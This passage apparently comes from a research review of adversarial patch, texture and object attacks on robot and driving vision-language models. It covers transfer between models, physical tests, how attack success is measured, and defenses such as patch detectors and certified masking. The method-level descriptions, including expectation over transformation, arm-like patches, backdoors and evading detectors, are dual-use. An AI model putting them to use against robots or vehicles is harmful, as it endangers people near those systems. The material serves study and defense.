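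EDPA patches were much less effective against OpenVLA when computed on its ancestor, Prismatic-7B, than on OpenVLA itself. Xu and colleagues made OpenVLA fail every task with a patch computed on its own encoders. When Pang and colleagues computed a patch on Prismatic-7B, OpenVLA failed 53.8% of its tasks, compared with 51.0% under random noise. The two experiments differ in other ways, but one would expect this gap if fine-tuning had moved OpenVLA's encoder away from the public version.

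Pang and colleagues also found that the patch moved single actions only about 12% farther from the correct ones than a random patch did. But on the same tasks, the robot's success rate was 27 percentage points lower than with the random patch. Small errors that build up over many steps could explain why success fell so much when single actions changed so little.

The attacker doesn't need images of the place where the target robot works. With patches computed on photographs of real robots, OpenVLA's success rate in the simulator was 32.9%, almost the same as with patches computed on simulated images.

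The attack failed against π0.5, which completed 93.6% of its tasks with a patch computed on PaliGemma and 94.6% with a random one. Pang and colleagues suggest that training changed much of PaliGemma, and that π0.5 smooths out disturbances because it refines its actions in several steps. They didn't test the two explanations separately.

### A patch that looks like the robot's arm

Other attackers have a VLA, but not the victim's, as in *When Robots Obey the Patch*. According to Pang and colleagues, its method computes a patch on one VLA to break the match between image and text, capture the model's attention and disturb the predicted action. With a patch covering 10% of the image, a different model completed only about a fifth of its tasks. When Pang and colleagues kept only the part of the method that works without a VLA, OpenVLA still completed 41.5% of its tasks.

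Fu, Jiang and colleagues (*VLA-Hijack*, 2026) start from the earlier finding that adversarial patches often come to resemble robot arms. They argue that a VLA has to find its own arm in the image before it can plan a movement, so an attack on this step should work on many models. Their patch weakens the features of the image regions that get the most attention, which usually include the arm. It also makes its own features resemble an arm's, using words such as "claw" and the average features of the real arm as targets.

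The patch was computed on the version of OpenVLA trained for the Spatial tasks. The table compares the failure rates it caused with those UADA caused, averaged over the versions of each model. Each version ran 500 simulated trials.

| Victim | No patch | Random noise | UADA | VLA-Hijack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial version (white-box) | 16.0% | 26.8% | 100% | 100% |
| OpenVLA, three other versions | 28.7% | 33.5% | 96.2% | 99.9% |
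| UniVLA, four versions | 5.1% | 6.9% | 18.4% | 73.6% |
| CronusVLA, four versions | 8.3% | 9.6% | 12.7% | 21.1% |

Fu and colleagues report an average failure rate of 61.64% for the eleven unseen models, but the results vary widely. Three of the eleven are variants of the source model, and UADA transfers to those almost as well. The gain is large on UniVLA, although the failure rate there ranges from 25.2% on the Goal tasks to 100% on the Object tasks. The patch has only a modest effect on CronusVLA, which takes in several frames at once.

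The evidence that the robot arm explains the transfer, as Fu and colleagues propose, is also mixed. An ordinary picture of an arm made the source model fail 66.2% of its tasks, far more than random noise did. But on UniVLA and CronusVLA, the failure rate was less than four percentage points higher with the picture than with noise. UniVLA also shares an ancestor with OpenVLA, which may account for part of the transfer.

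### Computing a pattern for many views

A digital patch reaches the model exactly as the attacker computed it, but printing shifts the patch's colors and lighting adds glare. A printed patch also looks different in every camera frame, appearing small and slanted at first, then large and partly covered by the robot's gripper, so noise that depends on exact pixel values rarely works after printing.

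Attackers therefore compute a pattern for many simulated views at once, a method called expectation over transformation. They minimize

(1/K) Σₖ L(Tₖ(δ)),

where δ is the pattern, each Tₖ is a random change such as a rotation or a shift in brightness, and L is the attack's loss. Suppose one pattern has a loss of 0.1 in a single view and 0.9 in four others, while a second has a loss of 0.4 in all five. The averages are 0.74 and 0.40, so the search prefers the second pattern, although the first is much better in its one good view.

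The method computes a pattern to withstand only the changes that the attacker simulated. For instance, the crosswalk patches were computed with brightness changes of up to 10%, far less than the difference between noon and dusk.

### Billboards and painted cars in a simulator

*Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) used the same three driving models and two scenes as the transfer study, which comes from the same research group. The patches made the models recommend the attacker's action in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames. Without a patch, the models made unsafe recommendations in 3.8% to 6.3% of frames. The attack usually lasted six to eight frames in a row, or three to four seconds. It failed when the advertisement was very far away or very close.

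The methods described in both studies are closer to open-loop evaluation, although both call their tests closed-loop. The researchers recorded the car's approach, took a frame every half second and asked the model what to do. Neither study reports that a model's answer changed the car's path or caused a collision. The tests compare a patch with no patch, so they don't show how an ordinary colorful advertisement would affect the models. One passage describes only queries to Dolphins during the search, so it is unclear whether the other two models had patches of their own.

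*Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* covers an entire car with a computed texture instead of a flat patch. The texture disturbs the features in the encoder and projector of Dolphins, the model that describes the car and chooses how to drive. The attack succeeded in 78% of planning tests, 56% of prediction tests and 28% of perception tests. A random texture succeeded in none of them.

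Computing the attack for many views made it more successful in the study. The attack was weakest at the shallowest camera angle, so the researchers used that angle three times as often as the others during the search. This raised the average success rate from 45% to 50%, and adding views at several scales raised it to 54%.

A workshop could paint the camouflage on a real car, but all of the test images come from the CARLA simulator. The camera was 5 or 10 meters from the car, looking down at an angle of at least 22.5°. The success rate fell from 78% at 5 meters to 56% at 10 meters. A dashboard camera sees the car ahead almost horizontally and often from much farther away, so the attack would probably be harder on a real road than in any of the test conditions. The paper also says that the attack works mainly in white-box settings.

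### A tablecloth and a small ball

In *RefCloth*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) computed a pattern for a simulated tablecloth on OpenVLA-OFT, then tested the same cloth unchanged against two unseen models, π0 and π0.5. Each figure in the table comes from 400 simulated runs, or 1,200 for the random patterns.

| Tablecloth | π0 tasks completed | π0.5 tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.8% | 94.0% |
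| Plain | 75.8% | 92.8% |
| Random patterns | 56.0% | 86.4% |
| RefCloth | 13.3% | 49.0% |

These unusually good controls separate the effects of having a cloth, a busy pattern and the computed pattern. The computed pattern has by far the largest effect on both models.

The result also weakens Pang and colleagues' explanation for their failure against π0.5. Both π0 and π0.5 refine their actions in several steps, yet the cloth disrupted them. The cloth's size is one likely reason it worked where Pang and colleagues' patches failed. In one example, it filled 14.3% of one camera's image and 55.7% of the other's, while the patches covered 5%. Most of the harm came through the robot's wrist camera, which moves close to the table.

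A pattern on a real cloth would still have to work despite differences between simulated and real images. Liu and colleagues found differences even between two simulators, one used to compute the pattern and the other to test it. The model's internal features for a plain cloth differed by 9% to 26% between the two. They reduced the problem by measuring the pattern's effect against a plain cloth drawn by the same program. Wrinkles and kitchen lighting would add differences that neither program shows.

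Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, moved an object from simulation to a real robot. Their Universal Adversarial Object is a ball with a 3-centimeter radius and a computed texture. They tested it on π0 and on RDT, a model for robots with two arms. In simulation, the ball lowered the success rate by 31.2 to 39.9 percentage points, averaged over 13 tasks. In cluttered scenes with changing light, the models completed only about a third of their tasks without the ball and about 2% with it.

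The researchers then 3D-printed the ball and tried five of the tasks on a physical two-armed robot. RDT's success rate fell from 43.2% to 17.6%, and π0's fell from 60.2% to 28.4%. These drops were about 82% as large as those on the same tasks in simulation.

The paper doesn't give the number of physical runs, and this matters because the results are surprisingly uniform. For all ten combinations of model and task, the drop in physical tests is 79% to 84% of the drop in simulation. Even with 50 runs per condition, chance alone would usually move each ratio by about 20 percentage points or more. The study also didn't test a plain ball for comparison, so part of the effect may come from having an unfamiliar object on the table.

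The ball is universal in the sense that one texture works on many tasks and on two models. The search for that texture queried both models for about a week of computing time, so the result doesn't show whether the ball works on unseen models.

The physical tests of CAD, TRAP and TRACO were small too, with at most 50 trials per attack pattern.

### Precise goals carry over less well

Most of the attacks that transferred in these tests had no precise goal. For VLA-Hijack, RefCloth and the ancestor attack, any failed task counts as a success. RefCloth's objective doesn't specify which wrong object the robot should pick, so a failure can look like task redirection even though the attacker couldn't have chosen the object. In one run, the robot put milk in the basket instead of ketchup, and in another, it put in a green bottle.

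Imperfect transfer is more likely to spoil a precise attack than a coarse one. In the earlier example, fine-tuning changed a shift of (1, 0) to (0.7, 0.2). If the attacker only wants the robot to fail, the stray 0.2 doesn't hurt the attack and may even help it. If the attacker wants to hide the bowl without changing anything else, the 0.2 may alter another object, and the 0.7 may be too weak to hide the bowl.

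The driving patches are the best evidence that a chosen action can transfer, since they made unseen models recommend accelerating or turning right in well over half of the frames. But they also disrupted other parts of the models' perception. Fernandez and colleagues searched the models' descriptions for words such as "pedestrian" and found them in Dolphins' descriptions of 92.3% of crosswalk frames without a patch and 21.2% with one. Descriptions of the highway barrier also became rarer, although the patch used in that scene was designed to change only the steering.

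LeapVAD sometimes recommended actions that did not match what it perceived. At the crosswalk, its descriptions contained a word for a pedestrian in 48.2% of frames, yet it recommended the unsafe action, accelerating, in 68.4%. If both figures cover the same frames, at least 16.6% of frames had both a pedestrian word and a recommendation to accelerate. LeapVAD may have perceived the pedestrian and still recommended accelerating in fewer frames than that, because a search for the word would also count "no pedestrian ahead".

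Attacks on single objects and whole tasks have worked either on unseen models or in the physical world, but not both at once. AdvEDM-R worked on unseen commercial models, but it used digital noise and changed only the models' descriptions. TRAP and TRACO redirected physical robot arms, but they used patches computed on the same model they attacked.

Readable signs like those in CHAI may transfer to unseen models better than computed patterns do. The word "proceed" means the same thing to any model that can read, so the attack depends less on quirks shared by two encoders. No test of computed patterns described so far combines an unseen model, a physical object and control over one object or a whole task.

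### Attacks outside research

There seems to be no public record of anyone using an adversarial pattern against a VLM-driven vehicle or robot outside research. The studies above support their threat models with plausible scenarios, such as a hacked billboard, and earlier experiments. Fernandez and colleagues cite the stickers that fooled traffic-sign classifiers as a precedent, but those were also a research demonstration.

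This lack of reported attacks is only weak evidence that the attacks are impractical. There may have been few targets so far, and an attack would be hard to recognize afterward. A robot that drops a bowl because of a pattern on the tablecloth looks the same as one that drops it by mistake. To tell the two apart, an investigator would need the camera images from the moment of failure and a way to rerun the model with the pattern removed.

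## How is robustness measured, and what do the scores leave out?

Suppose a user asks a robot arm to put a bowl on a plate, and an attacker wants the bowl on the stove. Under attack, the arm moves toward the stove for a third of the run, then hovers over the table until time runs out. The attack success rate (ASR) for this run depends on what a study counts. It is 100% if the study counts any change in the model's output or any failure of the user's task, 33% if it counts the share of actions that match the attacker's, and 0% if it counts only runs where the bowl reaches the stove.

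### Four quantities with one name

The table gives one published result for each way of counting.

| What counts as success | Attack and victim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The answer changes | STCA on Dolphins, nuScenes videos | 47.1% of videos |
| The task fails | EDPA on OpenVLA | 100% of runs |
| The action matches the attacker's target | Roadside patch on Dolphins, crosswalk | 76.0% of frames |
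| The robot completes the attacker's task | TRACO patches on five VLAs | 53.5% of runs |

These figures don't show that EDPA is the strongest attack or STCA the weakest. A robot can fail a task in many more ways than it can complete the attacker's task, so the 53.5% in the last row is arguably more impressive than the 100% in the second. STCA's score depends on word overlap, which can miss a reversed decision. The scores also use different units, which matters because a car can pass a crosswalk safely even if the model gives the wrong advice in some frames.

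The starting points also differ, since a robot often fails a task without any attack but rarely completes an attacker's task by accident.

Readers can't convert one of these rates into another, even for the same attack. DURA's black-box patches made OpenVLA fail 86.0% of its tasks, but the robot performed the attacker's target action in 67.3% of steps.

### Failures that the attack didn't cause

A failure rate includes tasks that the robot would have failed without an attack. Han and colleagues ran two controls for DURA, one with no patch and one with a harmless patch. They also adapted TMA, the older attack that forces a preset action, to work without access to the model's weights. The table shows the share of tasks that OpenVLA failed.

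| Condition | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 15.3% | 11.6% | 20.8% | 46.3% | 23.5% |
| Harmless patch | 27.0% | 38.0% | 26.0% | 67.0% | 39.5% |
| Adapted TMA | 43.0% | 36.0% | 30.0% | 60.0% | 42.3% |
| DURA, black-box | 100% | 96.0% | 68.0% | 80.0% | 86.0% |

The adapted TMA caused hardly more failures overall than a harmless patch, and fewer on Object and Long, although it looks moderately successful compared with the first row. DURA's average is far above both controls, but its margin ranges from 73 percentage points on Spatial to 13 on Long.

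*BadVLA* (2025), a study of backdoor attacks, offers a way to correct for such failures by comparing the tampered model with a clean one. Its formula is

ASR = min(1, (1 − S_trigger / B_trigger) · (S_clean / B_clean)),

where S is the tampered model's success rate, B is the clean model's, and the subscripts show whether the trigger is present. The second factor lowers the score if the tampering also harms the model when there is no trigger. A patch doesn't change the model, so for a patch attack this factor is 1.

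OpenVLA succeeds in 60.5% of runs with the harmless patch, which is the baseline. Under DURA it succeeds in 14.0%, so the corrected ASR is 1 − 14.0/60.5, or 77%. Under the adapted TMA it succeeds in 57.7%, so the corrected ASR is 1 − 57.7/60.5, or about 5%. The correction lowers DURA's score slightly and removes nearly all of TMA's.

The same control is missing from attack precision, DURA's measure of how often the robot performs the target action. Han and colleagues conclude that the computed pattern causes the freezing, not the mere presence of a patch, but they compare the attack only with runs without a patch. That comparison can't show which is responsible, because a harmless patch might also make the arm hesitate. If the target action is to stay still, any motionless steps that patch caused would count as matches.

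### What AttackVLA standardizes

In *AttackVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to make attacks on VLAs comparable by running many of them in one framework. The framework covers data collection and model training and use, so it can test backdoors as well as adversarial perturbations. The simulated tests use the four LIBERO suites and three models (OpenVLA, SpatialVLA and π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs tokens). The physical tests use a Franka arm.

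AttackVLA also defines three attack success rates (ASRs). Untargeted ASR is the share of tasks that fail, static ASR is the share of runs in which the arm never moves, and targeted ASR is the share in which the robot carries out a whole sequence of actions that the attacker chose. In 2025, Li and colleagues found no existing attack that made a robot carry out such a sequence, so they built a backdoor that did, in 58.4% of simulated runs on average. TRAP and TRACO have since redirected robots without tampering with their training.

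In the benchmark, TMA made OpenVLA fail every task, but SpatialVLA failed 54.7% of tasks and π0-FAST 24.8%, so results on OpenVLA alone can mislead. Li and colleagues suggest that OpenVLA is easier to attack because of its simple way of dividing movements into bins. This remains a guess because the three models differ in many other ways.

A shared framework doesn't remove every difference between studies. Like AttackVLA, Han and colleagues ran TMA on π0-FAST in LIBERO and counted failed tasks, but they report 58.0%, more than twice AttackVLA's figure. On the Goal suite, they report 78.0%, compared with AttackVLA's 15.8%. An attack's name evidently doesn't specify many details, such as the size and position of the patch.

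AttackVLA defines static ASR over whole runs, but its three average results for FreezeVLA match the shares of single altered images that the original study reported as making a model freeze. The benchmark therefore seems to have reused those per-image results, and it provides little new evidence that an arm stays frozen.

Li and colleagues warn that untargeted ASR mixes an attack's effect with the model's own limitations, and their physical test illustrates the problem. With a printed TMA patch in the scene, the arm failed 42.5% of its tasks. The paper's main text gives no failure rate for that setup without the patch, but backdoored versions of the same model failed 40% of the time with no trigger. If the model in the TMA test was about as unreliable without the patch, the patch had almost no effect.

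### Counting delay

An attack can also slow a robot down without making it fail, and an ordinary ASR ignores this. Wang, Han and colleagues, who computed patches from the first frames of a run, therefore also report a normalized ASR. A failed run scores 1. A successful run scores

max(0, T_attack − T_normal) / (T_max + 1 − T_normal),

where T_attack and T_normal are the numbers of steps with and without the attack, and T_max is the step limit. If a task normally takes 100 steps, takes 180 under attack and has a limit of 300, the score is 80/201, or about 0.40. A run that finishes on the last permitted step scores 200/201, just below a failure, and a run that finishes early scores 0.

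The two measures can differ widely. OpenVLA failed only 12.0% of the Long tasks under UADA patches computed from 10 frames, but the normalized ASR was 73.3%. The failures account for 12.0 points of that score. The other 61.3 come from the 88% of runs that succeeded, so those runs had an average delay score of about 0.70. If a normal run took 270 of the 520 permitted steps, 0.70 would mean about 175 extra steps.

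The normalized ASR depends on the step limit as well as the delay. A delay of 80 extra steps scores 0.40 with a limit of 300 but 0.19 with a limit of 520. A factory manager might care about the 80 steps but not the limit, which the benchmark's designers chose. The average also combines failures and delays, so readers need the ordinary ASR as well to tell them apart.

### Scoring a drive

Closed-loop tests in the CARLA simulator usually report a driving score. Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, give the standard formula,

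driving score = R · P.

R is route completion, the percentage of the route the car covers. P is the infraction penalty, which starts at 1 and shrinks with every infraction. Each collision with a pedestrian multiplies it by 0.5, with a vehicle by 0.6 and with a fixed object by 0.65. Running a red light multiplies it by 0.7 and running a stop sign by 0.8. A car that covers 90% of its route, hits another vehicle and runs a red light has a penalty of 0.6 · 0.7 = 0.42 and a driving score of 90 · 0.42 = 37.8.

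Route completion can be perfect even when a car drives very badly. Sahu and colleagues tested attacks on two driving models, Transfuser and Interfuser, which are not VLMs. When they blurred Transfuser's camera images at every fourth step, the car still completed 100% of the route, but its driving score was 18. With the coefficients above, a penalty of exactly 0.18 can only come from two collisions with vehicles and one with a pedestrian.

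The driving score can also be nearly the same for very different failures. With every image blurred, Transfuser covered 65% of the route but had so many infractions, including collisions, that it scored 0.13. Under strong simulated electromagnetic interference, it scored 0.26 after covering only 0.26% of the route with no infractions.

Scores from a single route are also erratic. Interfuser scored 74.2 with no attack because it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time. Under several attacks, it finished the route without an infraction and scored 100. Interfering with a camera is unlikely to improve driving, so chance differences in traffic and timing better explain these gains. Sahu and colleagues ran all of these tests on one 1,130-meter route.

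### Do good answers predict good driving?

Open-loop evaluation scores a model's answers about recorded images, so a wrong answer has no effect on the next image. In closed-loop evaluation, if the car brakes late, it is closer to the pedestrian when the model has to choose its next action. Closed-loop tests can therefore show whether an error grows, whether the model recovers, and whether the car or robot arm hits anything. Open-loop results may overstate the danger of a mistake that the model would correct half a second later, or understate the danger of small errors that add up.

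*DriveHierarchy* (2026) measured how well VLMs' answers to questions about recorded scenes predict their driving in simulation. It scored 15 VLMs on three groups of these questions, then had them control a car in 100 simulated scenarios. It compared the question scores with the driving results using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two tests rank the models in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

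| Type of question | Correlation with closed-loop driving |
|---|---|
| What is in the scene, and where | 0.664 |
| Combining several views or moments | 0.596 |
| What will happen next | 0.418 |

Models that answer questions better tend to drive better, but there are large exceptions. Gemma-3 with 12 billion parameters and MiniCPM-V-4.5 scored 46.3 and 45.5 on the questions, but 0.7 and 5.4 on driving. Perhaps surprisingly, scores on questions about the future, which seem closest to planning, have the weakest correlation with driving scores.

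These correlations are imprecise because they come from only 15 models. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.9 for the highest correlation, and the interval for the lowest includes zero. All the models also drove badly, probably in part because they had to output steering and braking signals directly. The best averaged 12.6, apparently out of 100.

A training experiment in the same study is further evidence that an average score over questions is a poor guide to driving performance. The study trained Qwen3-VL, with 8 billion parameters, on different types of question. Training on questions about future behavior raised its average answer score by 7.1 points and its driving score from 0.9 to 4.6. Training on questions about several camera views and spatial relations raised the answer score by only 0.4 points but raised the driving score to 5.2.

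DriveHierarchy includes no attacks, so it doesn't show whether an attack that worsens a model's answers worsens its driving to the same degree. An attack could well weaken the relationship between answers and driving, because an attacker can search for changes that affect only one of them, as Feng and colleagues did with Alpamayo's explanations and planned paths.

### When a language model keeps the score

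Free text has no obvious right answer to compare with, so many attack studies use a language model to judge it. For example, *ADVEDM* used GPT-3.5-turbo. Little is known about how often these judges are wrong, and some studies, including the one by Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar, don't compare the judge's ratings with human ratings.

Simple arithmetic shows how much such errors could matter. Let s be the true success rate, m the share of successes that the judge misses, and f the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. The reported rate is then

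s · (1 − m) + (1 − s) · f.

If m and f are both 10%, a true rate of 80% appears as 74%, and a true rate of 5% appears as 14%. These figures are close to the results *ADVEDM* reports on the Dolphins benchmark, which are 74.5% for removing an object and 14.8% to 17.3% for the coarse baselines. The 10% is only an assumption, but an imperfect judge could make a strong attack look weaker and produce most of a weak attack's apparent success.

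The errors may not be random. GPT-3.5-turbo processes only text, so it can compare an answer with the expected one but can't check either against the photograph. A judge might also accept a fluent, plausible answer more readily than a clumsy one, which would favor attacks that leave the output looking normal. Errors also affect measures of what an attack preserves. *ADVEDM*'s semantic preservation rate counts an object as lost if the language model leaves it out of its second list.

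Replacing the judge with a mechanical rule removes these errors but introduces others, as with STCA's word overlap. A better remedy is to have people label a random sample of outputs without knowing which attack produced them. Their labels provide estimates of m and f, which readers can use to correct the reported rate.

### How much of a difference is chance?

Many attack studies use 100 scenes or fewer. If an attack succeeds in 74 of 100 independent trials, a 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 65% to 82%, so another attack that succeeds in 68 of 100 could easily be just as good. Even an attack that succeeds in all 100 trials could have a true success rate of 96%.

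Physical tests are usually much smaller. In Ye and colleagues' test, the robot picked up the attacker's object in 8 of 15 trials with TRACO's patch and in 4 of 15 with the baseline patch. If the two patches were equally effective, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 26% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.26), so the experiment doesn't show that TRACO's patch is better. If the true rates were 53% and 27%, the researchers would need about 50 trials with each patch to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

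The same small experiment is large enough to compare results with and without the patch. The robot picked up the attacker's object eight times with the patch and never in 15 trials without it. This difference gives a p-value of about 0.002, so the patch almost certainly had an effect.

These calculations assume independent trials, and robot tests often violate this. Han and colleagues, for example, measured attack precision with ten runs of each LIBERO task. If a patch works on some tasks and not on others, ten runs of one task provide less information than single runs of ten tasks. The effective number of trials is

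n / (1 + (k − 1) · ρ),

where n is the number of runs, k is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. With 100 runs, ten per task and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number is only 27. The interval for a 74% success rate then widens to about 55% to 87%. Averaging over several models has a similar problem when they all receive the same 100 scenes.

Researchers can learn more from the same number of runs by pairing them. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) ran new robot models and their baselines on the same 1,506 altered LIBERO tasks, once each. When the camera moved, one of the new models succeeded in 71 tasks that its baseline failed, while the reverse happened in 9, a gap that chance can't plausibly explain. For another new model the counts were 31 and 28, which is no evidence of a difference. An attack study could similarly run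 each arrangement of objects with and without the patch.

### Attacks and ordinary variation

Robots also fail when nobody attacks them. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on LIBERO tasks changed in seven ordinary ways: the camera's viewpoint, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image noise and the layout of the objects.

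The table shows the success rates of three models under four of these changes. For comparison, the last column gives the success rate under EDPA, the patch attack by Xu and colleagues.

| Model | No change | Camera | Starting pose | Lighting | Wording | EDPA patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% | 4.1% | 4.4% | 26.8% | 0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 85.8% | 81.5% | 35.2% |
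| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 79.6% | 61.0% | 53.9% |

Moving the camera harmed OpenVLA almost as much as a computed patch did, and it harmed π0 far more. The comparison is rough because the studies used different setups and no common scale relates patch size to camera angle. Still, a failure rate of nearly 100% on OpenVLA is weak evidence that an attack is sophisticated, since different lighting has nearly the same effect.

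Newer models perform much better under these changes. *ΔWAM* (2026) presents a model that succeeds in 87.8% of LIBERO-Plus tasks, 2.1 percentage points ahead of π0.5. The paper reports that changed viewpoints and large rearrangements of the objects remain difficult for the model.

LIBERO-Plus measures a model's average performance over a range of changes, whereas an attacker looks for the worst one, so a high score doesn't mean that the model can resist an attack. A robot that succeeds under 99 of 100 lighting conditions averages 99%, but an attacker who can choose the lighting makes it fail every time. Among the ten models in LIBERO-Plus, π0-FAST did best when the camera was moved, completing 66.4% of its tasks. DURA still made it fail 100% of the time, even without access to its weights.

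A failed attack doesn't prove that a model is safe, because a better search may find a stronger attack. In AttackVLA, TMA made π0-FAST fail 24.8% of its tasks, which looked fairly reassuring until DURA's result. Each attack gives only a lower bound on how badly the model can fail.

Fei and colleagues also found that apparent robustness can come from ignoring part of the input. When they deleted the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT still completed about as many of the Object tasks as it did with the instruction. Success fell to nearly zero when they asked for a different object in the same scene, and the models often still went for the original object. A model like this would score well against attacks that alter the instruction because it barely uses the instruction. A study of such attacks should first check that the model responds correctly to an ordinary change of instruction.

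*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) is a similar benchmark for driving, and its paired design suits attack studies well. It has 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA. The two routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains something unfamiliar, such as an animal where a pedestrian would usually be. The success rates of seven models were on average 22.8% lower on the unfamiliar routes than on the familiar ones.

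The choice of score changes how serious these drops look. Sun and colleagues hijacked the routes of two models, SimLingo and TCP. SimLingo's driving score fell by 13.2% and its success rate by 30.6%. TCP's driving score fell by only 0.8%, but its success rate fell by 19.7%.

In one Fail2Drive scenario that resembles an attack, a wall blocks the road, usually with a full-size picture of a road printed on it. The four strongest models went from nearly perfect scores to zero, although no search algorithm had designed the picture to fool them. An attack study that compares its patch only with an empty road therefore can't show whether its search algorithm produced the effect or whether any misleading picture would have done the same.

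### What a study of fine-grained attacks should report

A fine-grained attack is supposed to change one thing and leave the rest intact, so measuring it takes more than one rate. The table lists the minimum a study should report, with examples for two kinds of attack.

| What to report | Hiding a pedestrian from a driving model | Redirecting a robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| Target achieved | The model misses the pedestrian and makes the intended wrong decision | The arm completes the attacker's task |
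| Other behavior preserved | The car still obeys the light and avoids the truck | The arm moves normally and leaves other objects alone |
| Output valid | The control software can carry out the decision | The arm can carry out the actions within its joint and force limits |
| Controls | The same scenes unaltered, and with harmless noise of the same strength | The same arrangements with no patch, and with an ordinary picture of the same size |
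| Physical consequence | Collisions and near misses in a closed-loop test | Collisions, contact forces and damaged objects |

Existing measures roughly cover parts of this list. The Hijack Score measures whether the attack achieved its target, semantic similarity measures how much behavior was preserved, and Wu and colleagues' count of constraint violations measures the physical consequence.

The first three results need to be counted together in each trial. Suppose an attack hides the pedestrian in 80 of 100 scenes, and the rest of the model's behavior stays intact in 75. Both could happen in anywhere from 55 to 75 scenes, and the scenes where nothing else changed are likely to include the failed attacks. A study could remove this uncertainty with data it already has, by counting the trials in which the attack hid the pedestrian, preserved everything else and produced a valid decision.

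## Which defenses help, and against which attacks?

A developer can defend a model at four points: the camera image, the vision encoder, the written reasoning and the action sent to the motors. Researchers have mostly tested defenses at the first two, usually against attacks that ignore the defense, which favors the defender. An adaptive attacker, who knows about the defense, can account for it when searching for a perturbation. For example, if a detector raises an alarm above a certain score, the attacker can add a term to the search objective to keep the score below that level. Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that detectors are vulnerable to such attacks, and cite a 2017 paper in which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten detection methods.

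### Cleaning the camera image

*NutVLM* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) protects driving VLMs with a detector and two kinds of repair. The detector reconstructs the image in blocks and measures the error in each one. If most of the error lies in one connected region, NutVLM classifies the image as containing a patch and covers that region with gray. If the error is spread out, it classifies the image as having noise throughout and adds words to the prompt.

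The method for choosing these words is puzzling. It moves CLIP's embedding of the prompt toward CLIP's embedding of the attacked image in three steps, then adds the closest words from the VLM's vocabulary. If the noise has already shifted the image's embedding toward a false scene, this could move the prompt toward that scene too. The published example consists of fragments such as "remncar" and a few exclamation marks.

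The table shows Dolphins' scores without and with NutVLM. The noise column averages several measures over six types of question about the scene. The patch column gives a language model's rating of answers about traffic signs.

| Attack strength | Whole-image noise | Patches on traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 45.03 → 46.83 | 55.57 → 56.07 |
| 1 | 45.52 → 45.71 | 52.46 → 58.82 |
| 2 | 43.58 → 44.97 | 52.36 → 56.86 |
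| 3 | 43.56 → 44.59 | 51.14 → 56.14 |
| 4 | 40.86 → 41.74 | 50.86 → 53.64 |

NutVLM's defense against noise has little effect, and its largest gain came on images that had not been attacked. A working detector would leave those images unchanged, so this gain probably comes from false alarms or chance. The detector correctly classified only 71.89% of the driving images as clean, patch or noise. Under the strongest noise, NutVLM also lowered the score for questions about traffic lights from 59.03 to 54.77, a serious drawback for a car. At that noise strength, six older defenses, including JPEG compression, all scored worse overall than no defense.

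Covering patches helps more, probably because it removes the harmful pattern. The 4.89% improvement in the abstract is the sum of the average gains against noise (1.06 points) and patches (3.83 points). This sum is hard to interpret because the two gains come from different tests and scores.

Adding words to the prompt lowered the processing rate from 0.46 to 0.44 frames per second. This added only about 0.1 seconds per frame, but the model already needed more than two seconds for each one.

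The attacker couldn't adapt to NutVLM in the main tests, because the altered images came from the ready-made dataset that Wang and colleagues built with CAD. Peng and colleagues call this attack adaptive, but they mean that it is tailored to driving systems.

*RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defends robot arms against adversarial patches by using the model's attention to find them. A patch often attracts attention, but so do the gripper and the object it is reaching for, such as a bowl. RECLAIM uses the robot's joint angles to calculate where the arm and gripper should appear in the image, and discounts attention there. It then tries several local edits on the remaining suspicious regions, giving priority to edits that draw attention away from the region and make the model more certain of its next action. If no edit passes its checks, it leaves the image unchanged.

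Under UADA patches, RECLAIM raised OpenVLA's success rate on LIBERO from 0% to 52.92%, compared with 40.83% for a faster version of PAD, an older method for removing patches. Across four existing patch attacks, the success rate with RECLAIM ranged from 38.33% to 54.58%. With RECLAIM, each decision took 549 milliseconds on average, while OpenVLA normally needs about 170 on a consumer graphics card. A simulator usually waits for the model, so this delay may do more harm on a real robot.

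These attacks were not designed to evade RECLAIM. An adaptive attacker might put the patch on the robot's arm, where RECLAIM discounts attention. In tests by Yan and colleagues, a patch on the arm made OpenVLA fail every task. Such a patch might also get past RECLAIM, but this is a conjecture and an obvious one to test.

### A guarantee against small patches

*CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) defends against patches without having to find them. It uses a set of masks, each covering a different part of the image, chosen so that any patch up to a certain size lies completely under at least one of them.

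The model first computes an action Aᵢ with mask i in place. It then adds each mask j in turn and computes the actions Aᵢⱼ. CertVLA accepts Aᵢ only if

d(Aᵢⱼ, Aᵢ) ≤ τ · (Qᵢⱼ + ε) for every j,

where d is the difference between two actions, Qᵢⱼ is the usual difference for that pair of masks on clean images, τ is a tolerance and ε is a tiny constant.

Suppose the patch pushes the gripper to the left and lies under mask 2. With only mask 1 in place, the patch is visible and the model moves the gripper 5 millimeters left. When mask 2 is added, it covers the patch and the model moves the gripper 1 millimeter right. If the tolerance is 2 millimeters, these actions differ by too much, so CertVLA rejects the first one. If CertVLA starts with mask 2 instead, the patch stays hidden when other masks are added, and the actions will probably agree.

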